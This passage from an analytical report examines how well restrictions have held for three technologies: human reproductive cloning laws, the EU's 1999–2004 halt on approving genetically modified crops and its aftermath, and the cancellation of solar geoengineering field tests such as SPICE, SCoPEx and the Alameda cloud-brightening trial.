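Congress divided in the same way as the UN. The first bill came in March 1997, within days of the news about Dolly, and would have imposed a fine of up to $5,000 for cloning a human. Early the next year, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a bill that explicitly protected research and set a fine of $1 million only for placing a cloned embryo in a woman's uterus. Since then Republicans have mostly supported bills against cloning for both reproduction and research, while most Democrats have preferred bills like Feinstein's.

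Opponents of abortion call the Feinstein type a "clone-and-kill" law. It lets scientists create a cloned embryo but forbids anyone to implant it, so the embryo can lawfully only be kept frozen or destroyed. A legislator who regards the embryo as a human being can therefore oppose cloned babies and still vote against this kind of ban.

The House of Representatives passed a ban on all human cloning in July 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected a ban on reproductive cloning alone by 213 votes to 204. Congress did bar federal funding for research that destroys embryos, but that restriction doesn't apply to privately funded work.

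The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has partly filled the gap. In a 1998 letter to the boards that review research on human subjects, it asserted that existing law gave it authority over attempts to clone a child, that anyone who wanted to try needed its permission, and that it would refuse on safety grounds. The New Atlantis objects that the letter went only to those boards and led to no further action. Even so, an American clinic that wanted to offer cloning openly would need permission from a regulator that has said it would refuse.

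According to The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning*, seven states, including Arizona, Michigan and Virginia, prohibited both reproductive and research cloning in the summer of 2015. Another ten, including California, Illinois and Massachusetts, prohibited reproductive cloning but allowed research cloning. More than half of the states had no law on cloning.

Some of the state bans were temporary. California passed one in 1997 that was due to expire at the start of 2003, and replaced it in time. Louisiana let its ban lapse in 2003. Rhode Island's expired in 2010, and the state passed another three years later that was due to expire in 2017. Neither lapse seems to have led anyone to attempt a cloned birth.

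### What scientists can now do

In 2013, a team led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov made the first human embryonic stem cells by nuclear transfer in Oregon, one of the states without a cloning law. Hwang had claimed the same result in South Korea nine years earlier, but his data were fabricated. The Oregon team used its embryos for stem cell research and did not implant them, so the work showed that cloned human embryos can be made but did not test whether one could be carried to birth.

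Monkeys are the closest guide to whether a cloned human embryo could develop to birth. Mitalipov's group announced in 2010 that a cloned rhesus monkey fetus had developed a heartbeat before the pregnancy failed at 81 days. In January 2018, scientists in Shanghai presented two healthy macaques, Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua, cloned from the cells of a fetus. The team had transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogates to produce them. When it used cells from adults, it transferred 181 embryos to 42 surrogates and got two babies, which soon died. In 2024, a group that included leaders of the Shanghai team reported that a rhesus monkey cloned from fetal cells had survived for more than two years.

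The source of the cells matters because almost everyone who has wanted a human clone has wanted a copy of someone already born. If human cloning had the same results as the Shanghai work with adult cells, 42 women would receive embryos and none would end up with a living child.

Commercial interest has nevertheless reappeared. Tangermann's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies* describes an MIT Technology Review investigation into R3 Bio, a start-up that had announced plans for brainless monkey "organ sacks". According to the investigation, its founders also had in mind brainless human clones that might one day receive an ageing person's transplanted brain. The company categorically denies that it intends to create human clones, although a co-founder said that the team reserves the right to hold "hypothetical futuristic discussions" on the subject.

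### How well the restriction has held

| Restriction | Legal force | Coverage | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laws | Maximum prison terms from three months in Iceland to 30 years in France | About 46 countries | Little changed in two decades |
| US state laws | Yes | 17 of 50 states in 2015 | Lapses in Louisiana and Rhode Island |
| Council of Europe protocol | Binding where ratified, but without sanctions | 23 of 47 members in 2016 | Still in force |
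| UN declaration | None | All member states, in ambiguous terms | Still stands |

Bans on human reproductive cloning get nearly all their legal force from national laws, because the international texts carry no penalties.

Coverage is the weakest point. Most countries have no ban, and according to Langlois, most existing laws refer to nuclear transfer and so do not cover newer techniques, one of which already worries commentators. *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming* (McKay, 2026) describes clusters of stem cells that organise themselves and behave much like an embryo for several days, and notes that no American law determines when such a model stops being a replica. But the countries with bans include most of those with the best laboratories, and Pattinson and Caulfield expected that an attempt in a country without a ban would quickly provoke a legal response.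 The laws therefore cover more of the realistic danger than the number of countries with bans suggests.

The bans on reproductive cloning have survived changes of government and two decades of scientific progress. Greely found in 2020 that the laws had not changed substantially in that time. Restrictions on research cloning have been less stable. Australia, for example, replaced its ban with a licensing system in 2006. The hardest test of the reproductive bans would be a safe cloning method, which does not yet exist. Pattinson and Caulfield point out that people can support the same ban because they think cloning is always wrong or because they think it is too dangerous for now. If cloning became as safe as IVF, the second group would have no reason to support the ban, and nobody knows how large that group is.

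No cloned human birth has been confirmed anywhere, including in the three-quarters of countries that have no ban. Compliance with the bans therefore looks perfect, but the laws cannot be the whole explanation. Low demand may be a large part of it, though the laws have probably contributed. Jose Cibelli, one of the first scientists to try to clone human embryos, told MIT Technology Review that the obstacles to a project like the one attributed to R3 Bio included the law, the danger and the lack of an artificial womb. Without an artificial womb, he said, somebody would have to persuade a woman to carry an abnormal fetus.

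## Genetically modified crops in Europe and blocked approvals

Genetically modified crops were already finished products when they reached Europe, unlike cloned babies, which legislators banned before anyone could make them. The EU had approved several GM crops by the time the campaign against them took hold. Campaigners blocked further approvals without a new law because enough governments stopped applying the existing one. Approvals resumed in 2004, but European farmers still grow almost no GM crops.

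Farmers in the EU grow one GM crop, a maize called MON810 from the American company Monsanto. It carries a bacterial gene for a protein that kills the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels into maize stalks. The EU approved it in 1998, and it is the only GM crop they may plant today.

### How approval worked

Under the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990), a company that wanted to run a field trial applied to one country's authority, which had 90 days to decide. Other countries could comment but had no vote. Approval to sell a crop was harder to get, because consent in one country opened the whole EU market and so every government had a say.

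| Step | Time limit | What an unwilling government could do |
|---|---|---|
| The company applies in the country where it will first sell the crop | 90 days | Reject the application, if it is the country concerned |
| The Commission, the EU's executive, forwards a favourable application to all member states | 60 days | Object, giving reasons |
| If an objection stands, the Commission drafts a decision and national officials vote on it | At the chairman's discretion | Withhold its votes |
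| If the officials do not approve the draft, ministers vote in the Council | Three months | Withhold its votes |
| If the ministers do not act, the Commission adopts its own draft | None | Nothing |
| The first country's authority gives its written consent | None | Delay, although the directive obliges it to consent |
| The crop goes on sale | None | Ban it provisionally |

Both votes required a qualified majority, a large majority of votes weighted roughly by population. In 1999 the 15 member states had 87 votes in total and a decision needed 62, so any group of states with 26 votes could block it.

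If a minority kept ministers from reaching a decision for three months, the Commission had to adopt its own draft. The minority could therefore delay a crop but not stop it, as long as the Commission kept the application moving. The directive, however, set no deadline for the Commission to write that draft.

Once a crop had consent, Article 15 barred member states from blocking it, but Article 16 allowed a provisional ban if a government had "justifiable reasons" to think that the crop endangered health or the environment. The EU then had three months to decide the matter by the same voting procedure.

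### National bans, supermarkets and Green ministers

GM harvests began to reach Europe in 1996, the year scientists linked mad cow disease to a fatal human illness. Public opposition to the crops rose steeply over the next three years. From 1997, several governments used Article 16 to ban crops that the EU had already approved. The bans were officially provisional, but not in practice. Austria banned two kinds of maize, one from Monsanto and one from the Swiss company Novartis, and the EU's top scientific committee found no new evidence to support the ban. Even so, Mann (1999) reported for Reuters in December that the Commission was unlikely to take legal action soon against Austria, or against Luxembourg and France, which also had bans. The Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010) lists six countries whose bans later came before an international trade panel: Austria,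 France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg.

Article 15 applied to governments, so it could not require shops to stock GM products. Between March 1998 and the spring of 1999, campaigners got the major supermarket chains to remove GM ingredients from their products. The seed companies advertised heavily against the campaign, to little effect. The supermarkets gave up very little, since GM ingredients offered their customers slightly lower prices at best. No court or trade panel could overturn a supermarket's choice of ingredients, so this victory was harder to reverse than a ban.

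Campaigners also had allies among the environment ministers who met to decide the future of the 1990 directive. By mid-1999, Greens ran the environment ministries of France, Germany, Italy and Finland.

### The declarations of June 1999

Greece was the first to ask for a halt. Its deputy environment minister wrote to other governments in May, arguing that the EU should clear no new varieties until it had revised the directive, according to Coss (1999) in European Voice. EU environment ministers met in Luxembourg on 24 and 25 June and talked for more than 20 hours. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) reported that they rejected a formal moratorium but would in effect halt approvals. A formal moratorium was hardly an option, because the Council's lawyers had told the ministers that it could not suspend the directive, as a British minister explained in Hansard (1999).

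The governments of Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that, until the EU had full rules for labelling and tracing GM products, they would take steps to have "any new authorisations for growing and placing on the market suspended". Europaudvalget's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a Danish parliamentary document, gives the text of the declaration. The five governments had 30 votes, four more than they needed to block a decision, and represented about a third of the EU's people.

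Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden signed a second declaration. They intended to authorise no GM product "until it is demonstrated that there is no adverse effect" on health or the environment. Taken literally, this was stricter than the first declaration, although it sounded milder, because the EU could write the labelling rules the first required but no company could prove the absence of all harm. The president of Friends of the Earth later urged American senators to apply a similar standard to cloning. Spain continued to grow MON810 after signing. Only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither declaration.

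Jürgen Trittin, the German minister and a Green politician, told reporters that approvals would stop in practice, although ministers had no legal right to use the word "moratorium", according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999).

Having a Green minister evidently helped, but it was neither necessary nor enough for a government to sign. The Greens held the environment ministry in France and Italy, which supplied 20 of the five governments' 30 votes, and the other three could not have blocked anything alone. But those three signed without any Greens in government, while Germany and Finland, which had Green ministers, chose the milder text.

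The halt also depended on the Commission leaving more than a dozen pending applications alone, which it was not legally free to do. Ritt Bjerregaard, the acting environment commissioner, wrote to the French government that the Commission had "a clear legal obligation to pursue the procedures", BioWorld reported. Yet her spokesman told The Independent that the ministers' declaration would only underline current practice, since there was not going to be a sufficient majority for new products. The Commission had already put new applications on hold after research suggested that GM crops might endanger a butterfly. Bjerregaard was only acting commissioner because the whole Commission had resigned that March over allegations of fraud, and it was probably too weak politically to confront France. The new Commission that took office in September did not have this problem, but it still waited nearly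 five years to override the ministers.

### When the moratorium began and ended

Accounts of the moratorium give different dates because they count from different events.

| Date | Event | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 1998 | The EU's last approval of a GM crop before the halt | Start of the gap in crop approvals |
| October 1998 | Start of the halt in the American and Canadian trade complaint | The complainants' starting date |
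| June 1999 | The two declarations | The trade panel's starting date |
| August 2003 | The World Trade Organization (WTO) sets up its panel | The panel's end date |
| May 2004 | The Commission authorises a GM sweetcorn | The end of the halt in practice |

The most defensible dates for Europe's halt on approving genetically modified products are June 1999, when governments announced it, and May 2004, when the Commission approved a new product. That is just under five years, although the gap between crop approvals was about six years. An end date of August 2003 matters only for legal purposes, since no product was approved that month.

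The sweetcorn came from Bt11, an insect-resistant maize made by the Swiss company Syngenta. Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn* (2004) reports that ministers could not reach a qualified majority for or against it, so the Commission decided. It used the same kind of default power that the 1990 directive had given it. The approval covered eating the corn but not growing it. The EU had already allowed imports of Bt11 grain since 1998, and manufacturers were using it for oil, flour and syrup, according to the European Commission's *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004).

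The EU did not approve a new genetically modified crop for cultivation until 2010, when it accepted Amflora, a potato engineered to make industrial starch. Amflora is no longer grown in Europe.

### The rules that replaced it

The five governments had made their halt conditional on new rules, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001). It replaced the 1990 directive in October 2002. According to a British minister's answer of 6 July 1999, printed in Hansard (1999), the agreement behind it limited a first consent to ten years, set clear timetables for decisions, and required companies to phase out harmful antibiotic marker genes, which scientists insert to see which cells have taken up new DNA. The ten-year limit may be the most useful to campaigners, because it makes companies reapply. The directive is still in force, although a 2026 regulation has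 changed the rules for some gene-edited plants.

In July 2003 the EU added two regulations on labelling and traceability, which took effect in April 2004. Food and animal feed made from GM crops must carry a label even if no modified DNA remains in it. The rules allow accidental traces of approved GM material up to 0.9% without a label. Every firm from the farm to the shop must keep records of what it bought and sold. But meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no label.

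The European Food Safety Authority now assesses the risks for the whole EU, but the voting works much as before. Milling MEA's *EU approves new GM soybean for food and feed use* describes a typical case, in which member states did not reach a qualified majority for or against, and the Commission authorised imports but not cultivation. Members of the European Parliament (2026) were still debating such decisions this year, and their resolution on renewing the authorisation of one GM maize refers to a series of earlier objections.

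### The trade case and the right to refuse

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the WTO in May 2003. American maize exports to the EU had fallen from about $300 million a year before the halt in approvals to less than a tenth of that. American farmers mix GM and conventional grain, so a shipment might contain varieties the EU had not approved, and a single one made the whole shipment unsaleable there.

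The panel reported in September 2006. According to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case summary by the US Trade Representative's office, the panel found that a general moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003, although the EU had denied this. It also found that the EU had caused "undue delay" for 24 of the 27 products in dispute. The panel ruled against all the national bans because the governments had not based them on proper risk assessments.

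The WTO panel did not decide whether GM food is safe or whether the EU's approval law was legal, and it declined to rule on the general status of the precautionary principle. In ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, the law professor Sungjoon Cho argues that the panel avoided the harder scientific question by treating the moratorium as a procedural delay rather than a measure in its own right. The panel told the EU to end the moratorium only "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. Cho wonders whether the ruling was worth the three years and thousand pages it took.

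The ruling probably changed little. The EU had resumed approvals two years earlier, and it told the WTO (2010) that by December 2010 it had authorised 34 GM products since the panel was created. Only one of these, Amflora, was a new crop for European fields. The complaint may have led the Commission to act sooner in 2004, but the labelling rules that the five governments had asked for were also ready by then, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008, then agreed to suspend the arbitration a month later and never revived it. Canada and Argentina settled for regular meetings with EU officials. Canada held one by videoconference on 17 December 2025 (Global Affairs Canada, 2026).

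Most of the national bans that the panel had ruled unlawful stayed in force after the case, and in 2015 the EU gave governments a legal way to keep them. Directive 2015/412 allows a member state to refuse cultivation for reasons such as farm policy or land use, without claiming that the crop is dangerous. According to a report by American agricultural officials, reposted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021), 19 countries had banned MON810 in all or part of their territory.

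*Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025), a report from the US Department of Agriculture's office in Madrid, names nine countries that did not opt out of growing GM crops, including Spain, Portugal, Sweden and Romania. Spain had worried that letting countries opt out would split the common market, but it voted for the change. The Madrid office thinks Spain hoped that countries free to refuse a crop at home would stop blocking it for everyone else. This was a sensible bargain, but so far it has produced no new crops. Monsanto had already said in 2013 that it would seek no further approvals for growing GM crops in Europe (ISAAA, *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%*, 2013).

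### A limit on growing, not on use

| Place | Year | Land under GM crops, hectares |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 2016 | 136,338 |
| EU | 2025 | 70,000 to 74,000 |
| United States | 2025 | About 75 million |
| World | 2025 | 216 million |

The United States has about a thousand times as much land under GM crops as the EU. It had about 75.2 million hectares in 2025, calculated from the 75.4 million for 2024 in Seed World's *Adoption Record* (2025) and the 0.2% fall the next year reported in AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. ISAAA (2026), an organisation that promotes agricultural biotechnology, gives a higher estimate of 79.9 million for 2024. More than 90% of American maize, soya and upland cotton is GM, according to USDA's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*. The total GM area is probably similar in 2026, since USDA's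 *Acreage* (2026) puts maize and soya at 180.7 million acres, and 90% of that would be about 66 million hectares.

Estimates of how much MON810 the EU grows differ because sources disagree about Portugal. Spain planted almost 70,000 hectares in 2025. Guerrero puts this at about 95% of the EU total, with the rest in Portugal. But the French monitoring group Inf'OGM (2024) found that Portuguese farmers had almost stopped growing it the year before. Noisette (2022) recorded in *Europe* that four countries still grew it in 2016.

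Politics explains only part of that decline. Guerrero calls MON810 obsolete and useful only where the corn borer is a serious pest. Spanish farmers can also get a better price for conventional maize sold as human food. But part of that price difference exists because food manufacturers avoid GM maize so they do not have to label their products.

The EU imports far more GM crops than it grows. Customs statistics do not separate GM soya from conventional soya, so there is no exact figure for the EU, but Spain's imports indicate the scale. Spain, the EU's largest importer of feed ingredients, buys nearly six million tonnes of soya beans and soya meal a year, almost all of it GM. At a typical yield of three tonnes per hectare, growing that much takes around two million hectares of foreign farmland, more than 25 times the area of GM crops in the whole EU.

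The trade is not shrinking either. EU consumption of soya meal in the 2024/25 season was the highest since 2008/09, according to eFeedLink (2026), and the U.S. Sustainability Alliance reports that American maize exports to the EU rose by 205% between 2024 and 2025. Donau Soja's *New Multicrop Report* (2025) describes a steep fall in Brazil's conventional soya crop, which may make it harder for buyers to avoid GM soya.

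The European restriction covers the feared activity well if that activity is planting GM seed in Europe, but poorly if it is using GM crops. Campaigners who worried about pollen and wildlife in Europe got most of what they wanted. The restriction achieved less for those who objected to GM farming anywhere, because much of it moved to Brazil and Argentina.

### Attacks on field trials

Some activists took direct action against field trials. *The genetically modified organism shall not be refused* (Van Dyck, Kenis and Stirling, 2021) begins its history of these actions in April 1987, when the Berkeley Greens in California uprooted a few thousand strawberry plants the night before the first authorised outdoor release of an engineered microbe. Protesters later interfered with trials in at least nine other countries, including France, Britain, Germany and the Philippines, and the attacks peaked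 in the 1990s and 2000s. Activists also staged small stunts, such as occupying Monsanto's offices dressed as superheroes, which got a great deal of press coverage.

The 1990 directive made trials an attractive target for campaigners. A company normally had to test a crop outdoors or supply an equivalent risk analysis before selling it, so a wrecked trial could delay its application. The directive also barred authorities from keeping a trial's location confidential.

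The effect of the attacks is harder to establish. The American officials who counted the national bans wrote that the threat of destruction discourages farmers from planting GM crops, but they also cited difficult marketing conditions. Guerrero finds very few notifications of trials in Spain and attributes this to the poor prospects of selling the crops, without mentioning sabotage. Poor market prospects seem the more important cause, because a company that loses a trial can repeat it, but few would bother without a market for the crop. The Flemish Institute for Biotechnology, whose potato trial in 2011 and 2012 was at the centre of the Belgian dispute, continued running trials in Belgium until at least 2019 and notified a maize trial in Spain in 2025.

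Critics of these attacks have a good argument that activists were destroying the evidence governments said they lacked. Seven governments had promised to wait until the crops were shown to be safe, which would be hard to do without field trials. Van Dyck and colleagues, who base their case on a decade of "activist research", reply that a trial also tests whether the public will tolerate the crop, and that people may refuse it for reasons such as patents and corporate control of seed. Safety data would not answer those objections. But neither declaration of June 1999 mentioned patents. Activists who saw corporate control as the real problem were relying on a halt that governments had justified on other grounds, so new safety and labelling rules could end it.

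### European caution or decentralised decisions

To explain Europe's resistance to GM food, the Congressional Research Service points to the food scares of the 1990s, which included mad cow disease and dioxin in Belgian meat and eggs. British authorities had at first insisted that people could not catch mad cow disease from beef, so Europeans had good reason to doubt official assurances about GM food. A common alternative explanation is that Europeans are simply more cautious than Americans.

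Caution does not explain the differences between European countries very well. Mad cow disease came from Britain, yet the British government opposed the moratorium on GM crop approvals and thought its own safeguards satisfactory. Spain has grown GM maize without a break since 1998, while Austria banned it. Before the moratorium, the EU also approved GM crops under the same directive that governments later declined to apply.

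Decentralised decision-making better explains how opposition in some countries led to a halt in all of them. Campaigners needed only a few sympathetic governments, not the Commission or a majority of Europeans, because each government could ban a crop at home and vote against the next one in Brussels. The resulting differences between national rules caused problems for companies, which began to support common EU rules, even strict ones. Because the stricter countries could block a weak compromise, harmonisation raised standards.

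This explanation is also incomplete, because the procedure was just as decentralised when crops were being approved. Public opinion and the will of particular governments changed between 1996 and 1999, and the food scares and the campaign both contributed. Harrison tries to separate their effects, estimating that protest added 30 to 50 percentage points to the chance of a moratorium. The timing is compatible with that range, but also with a lower figure, because mad cow disease would have frightened ministers even without the protests.

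Comparing imports with cultivation partly tests whether the EU's rules matter more than public caution. The public is wary of both, and governments deadlock over both. Imports get through because the Commission can authorise them for the whole EU, whereas a government can refuse cultivation on its own territory. This suggests that the rules matter more. The comparison is imperfect, though, because livestock farmers depend on imported soya and would fight to keep it, while hardly anyone in Europe depends on GM seed in the same way. Shoppers also see no GM label on meat from animals fed on imported GM soya.

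## Solar geoengineering field tests and cancelled experiments

Opponents of solar geoengineering objected to field tests before anyone was using the methods, whereas European activists pulled up GM crops when American farmers were already selling such crops. Three planned geoengineering tests stopped after controversy: SPICE in Britain, SCoPEx in Sweden and a sea-salt spray in Alameda, California. None would have released enough material to affect the climate.

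### How the cooling would work

The idea of cooling the Earth with stratospheric particles comes from volcanoes. A large eruption throws sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it reacts with water and oxygen to form a thin sulphate haze that reflects some sunlight back to space. *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013) reports that the Earth cooled by about 0.5°C for roughly two years after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991.

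Aircraft could release similar particles, but these fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep releasing more. If the releases stopped suddenly, the warming that the haze had been offsetting would return quickly, which researchers call termination shock. Sulphate also destroys ozone and heats the stratosphere. Because the haze doesn't remove carbon dioxide, the oceans would keep acidifying.

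Marine cloud brightening works lower in the atmosphere. A machine sprays very fine seawater, leaving salt in the air around which cloud droplets form. This spreads the cloud's water over more and smaller droplets, which reflect more light because they have more total surface. Splitting one droplet into eight of half the diameter, for example, doubles the surface of the same volume of water. University of Washington simulations suggest that brightening 15% of the world's marine clouds would cool the Earth by about 1°F (0.6°C), according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Secretive Experiment Released Salt Crystals Over San Francisco Bay*. The particles must be the right size, because large ones can make the cloud rain and very small ones have no noticeable effect.

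A small outdoor test can show whether a sprayer or hose works, how particles clump and spread, and how they react with the surrounding air. Scientists can feed those measurements into climate models. The test's effect on temperature or rainfall would be far too slight to detect. Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption released very roughly 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, about ten billion times the maximum of 2 kg of material that SCoPEx planned to release. Only something close to real use would test the climate's response directly, so the first deployment would also be an experiment.

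### SPICE

SPICE was a £1.6 million project run by several British universities with Marshall Aerospace. Most of it was modelling and laboratory work. In the outdoor test, a helium balloon would hold up a one-kilometre hose, and a pump would push about 150 litres of water, or two bathfuls, to the top. The engineers wanted to see how the balloon and hose behaved in the wind, because a working system would have to reach 20 km, according to the University of Cambridge's *SPICE Project announced at British Science Festival*. They planned to fly the balloon in October 2011 from a disused airfield in Norfolk.

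The ETC Group, an environmental organisation based in Canada, called the SPICE test the "Trojan Hose" and gathered about 60 organisations to demand its cancellation. The group's *Open letter about SPICE geoengineering test* (2011) accepted that the team would spray only water, but argued that the test's sole purpose was to develop hardware for spraying chemicals later. The campaigners also called the research a dangerous distraction from cutting emissions.

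The letter is dated 25 September. Four days later, the research council that funded SPICE postponed the test to allow "more engagement with stakeholders", according to Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring*. Watson (2011), the Bristol earth scientist who led SPICE, wrote on his blog that the council made the decision before the letter arrived. The council had set up a "stage-gate", a checkpoint the team had to clear before flying, and reviewers had already asked for wider consultation in mid-June. Watson had an obvious interest in denying that campaigners had caused the delay, but the June review supports his account. The British government also rejected the campaigners' arguments that autumn.

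The team cancelled the test in May 2012. Watson's statement, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*, gives two main reasons. No international rules existed for such experiments, and he personally found the test "somewhat premature", though many of his colleagues disagreed. There was also a patent application for a way of dispersing particles from a balloon. Hugh Hunt, the engineer in charge of the test, and Peter Davidson, a consultant who had been a mentor at the workshop where SPICE originated, had filed it before the project began. Most of the team learned the details a year into the project. Davidson told Cressey, in *Canceled*, that the funder had known he might have some intellectual property.

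Hunt himself said the team cancelled because the council had never given its permission and they had "had enough of waiting". By then, another postponement would have amounted to cancellation anyway, because the results would have come too late to help the rest of the project much.

The patent probably did more damage because there was a campaign against the test. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* reports that some team members feared the patent would give opponents ammunition. *Outdoor SRM Experiments*, from the information site SRM360, concludes that the patent, not the campaign, ended the test, but this separates the two too neatly.

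### SCoPEx

The Harvard scientists David Keith and Frank Keutsch first proposed SCoPEx in 2014. A balloon with propellers would rise to 20 km and release between 100 g and 2 kg of calcium carbonate, the mineral in limestone, to make a plume about a kilometre long and 100 metres wide. It would then fly back through the plume to measure it, and the team hoped to follow the plume for more than 24 hours. The Keutsch Group hoped that calcium carbonate would cause less heating and ozone loss than sulphate, but it does not occur naturally in the stratosphere, so nobody knows how it would react there.

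Harvard's SCoPEx team avoided some of SPICE's problems. Its key members promised not to file patents, and in 2019 Harvard appointed an independent advisory committee. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the propellers, winch and radio links without releasing any material. Hundreds of stratospheric balloons are launched worldwide each year.

In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that the SCoPEx test flight be cancelled. In its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the council objected that the technology could have catastrophic consequences and that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large. About a month later, the advisory committee recommended suspending the flight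 until the team had held a thorough public discussion in Sweden. Accounts differ on who formally stopped it. SRM360 names the Swedish government, while the Saami Council's supporters, in *Petition to shut down the SCoPEx project*, describe a joint decision by Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation. The Swedish state owns that company, so both accounts may describe the same event.

The ETC Group had opposed SCoPEx since 2015 without stopping it, but the Saami Council's objection succeeded in weeks. This was probably because a committee existed by then to weigh such objections, and because the team had failed to consult a specific community.

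Protest explains less of what happened before and after the suspension. Indigenous groups have said that protests drove an earlier planned flight out of the United States, but the Keutsch Group attributes the move to its American balloon operator's loss of launch services, Covid-19 and scheduling. *An Update on SCoPEx*, by Shaw and Stock, reports that the researchers stopped work in August 2023, more than two years after the suspension, and that Keutsch announced in March 2024 that he was no longer pursuing the experiment. It gives no reason. Ukrainska Pravda (2024) reported that the difficulties included media scrutiny and the committee's call for broad, formal public engagement. The ETC Group (2024) called the cancellation a victory for civil society and Indigenous organisations.

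### Alameda

The University of Washington put its sprayer on the flight deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in San Francisco Bay. It planned to spray sea-salt mist three times a day, four days a week, for 20 weeks. The team started in April 2024 without publicising the details widely, and city leaders learned more from The New York Times and other news outlets.

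In early May the city of Alameda asked for a pause in the experiment because it violated the museum's lease. The Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment* reports that the city's experts then found little or no risk from the spray. According to Karlamangla and Flavelle (2024), the council voted unanimously on 5 June to end the tests, overruling staff who had found no danger. Some residents and activists had objected, and opponents of geoengineering complained afterwards that the tests had begun without public notice or council review.

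The lease allowed the council to stop the experiment but doesn't explain why it did, since the council could have consented instead. Resentment at not being informed may have mattered more than fear of salt. SPICE had the opposite problem. Watson's team announced its test at a science festival before it had permission to fly, and then had to defend a date it could not meet.

| | SPICE | SCoPEx | Alameda |
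|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | Letter from about 60 organisations, apparently after the decision to postpone | Saami Council and Swedish groups, probably decisive in 2021 | Some residents and activists |
| Patent | A main reason for cancelling | Not a stated reason | Not a stated reason |
| Permission | Funder never gave it | American launch fell through | Lease violated, then consent refused |
| Advisory board | Asked for more consultation | Recommended suspension | Not a stated reason |
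| Researchers' own doubts | Yes, from the project leader | Not a stated reason | Not a stated reason |

These records support the order of Harrison's estimates, which credited protest with more influence over SCoPEx than over SPICE.

### Do small tests lead to deployment?

Stilgoe and colleagues, two of whom worked on SPICE, interviewed 29 campaigners, scientists and others about the balloon test. They chose people with critical but constructive views, so the sample does not represent the public. Hardly any interviewees thought the test itself was risky. One said the trial was safe in itself, but the team had a reason for running it, "and the reason is risky".

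This slippery-slope argument needs a mechanism, and the philosopher Dale Jamieson supplied one when he warned that "in many cases research leads unreflectively to development". A successful test justifies a larger one. Meanwhile, researchers build careers, engineers build equipment and somebody may file a patent, all of which give people reasons to continue. Opponents add that the prospect of a cheap remedy could weaken efforts to cut emissions, even if nobody ever uses it.

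Geoengineering Politics (2011) reports that the British government told campaigners against SPICE that geoengineering research "is not a first step to deployment". That claim is too general, because it fits some tests better than others. SPICE tested a delivery system, so its opponents had some reason to see it as a step toward deployment. SCoPEx studied chemistry and mixing, and its designers chose a balloon rather than an aircraft because aircraft are more likely to be used for deployment. Even in SPICE's case, Watson noted that planes capable of carrying sulphur dioxide to the stratosphere already exist, so deployment would not depend on developing a hose.

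Keutsch told Harvard SEAS that he worries current models make solar geoengineering "look too good". Measurements that confirmed this would make deployment less likely. Hunt argued that some country will probably try the method regardless, and that it is better to understand it beforehand than during a crisis.

Field tests could make deployment safer, as supporters argue, and also more likely, as opponents argue. Suppose that without tests there is a 10% chance that somebody deploys stratospheric particles, and a 50% chance that any deployment goes badly because so little is known. The overall chance of a bad outcome is then 5%. If tests halve the chance that a deployment goes badly to 25%, they reduce the overall risk only if the chance of deployment stays below 20%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good evidence for the real ones. The calculation also doesn't address the objection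 that deliberately managing the climate is wrong even when it goes well.

One proposed compromise would let scientists run very small experiments freely but ban any large enough to have a detectable effect on the environment. Stilgoe and colleagues doubt that the public would accept it, because people object to the purpose of a test as well as its size. They point to E-PEACE, a cloud experiment from about the same time as SPICE, which was clearly relevant to geoengineering but was not labelled as such and attracted less attention. This contrast helps explain the opposition but is a problem for the slippery-slope argument, since knowledge from an unlabelled experiment is just as useful to someone who wants to deploy the technology.

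Some recent evidence supports concern about the line between research and use. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded three crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other actors. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that no group reached agreement on how to govern stratospheric particles, and that players used the unclear boundary between research and deployment to protect experiments at home. Role-play is weak evidence of how real governments would act, but they would have the same incentive to protect their own experiments.

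### What went ahead anyway

Some experiments released material with little controversy, or despite it. A Russian team led by Yuri Izrael released particles in the lower atmosphere between 2008 and 2010. The SATAN project followed with balloon flights in 2021 and 2022, and on one of them it put roughly 400 g of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. That amount is within the range SCoPEx had planned for its mineral dust, and the release came around the time SCoPEx's particle-free flight in Sweden was on hold. Other researchers questioned SATAN's scientific merit.

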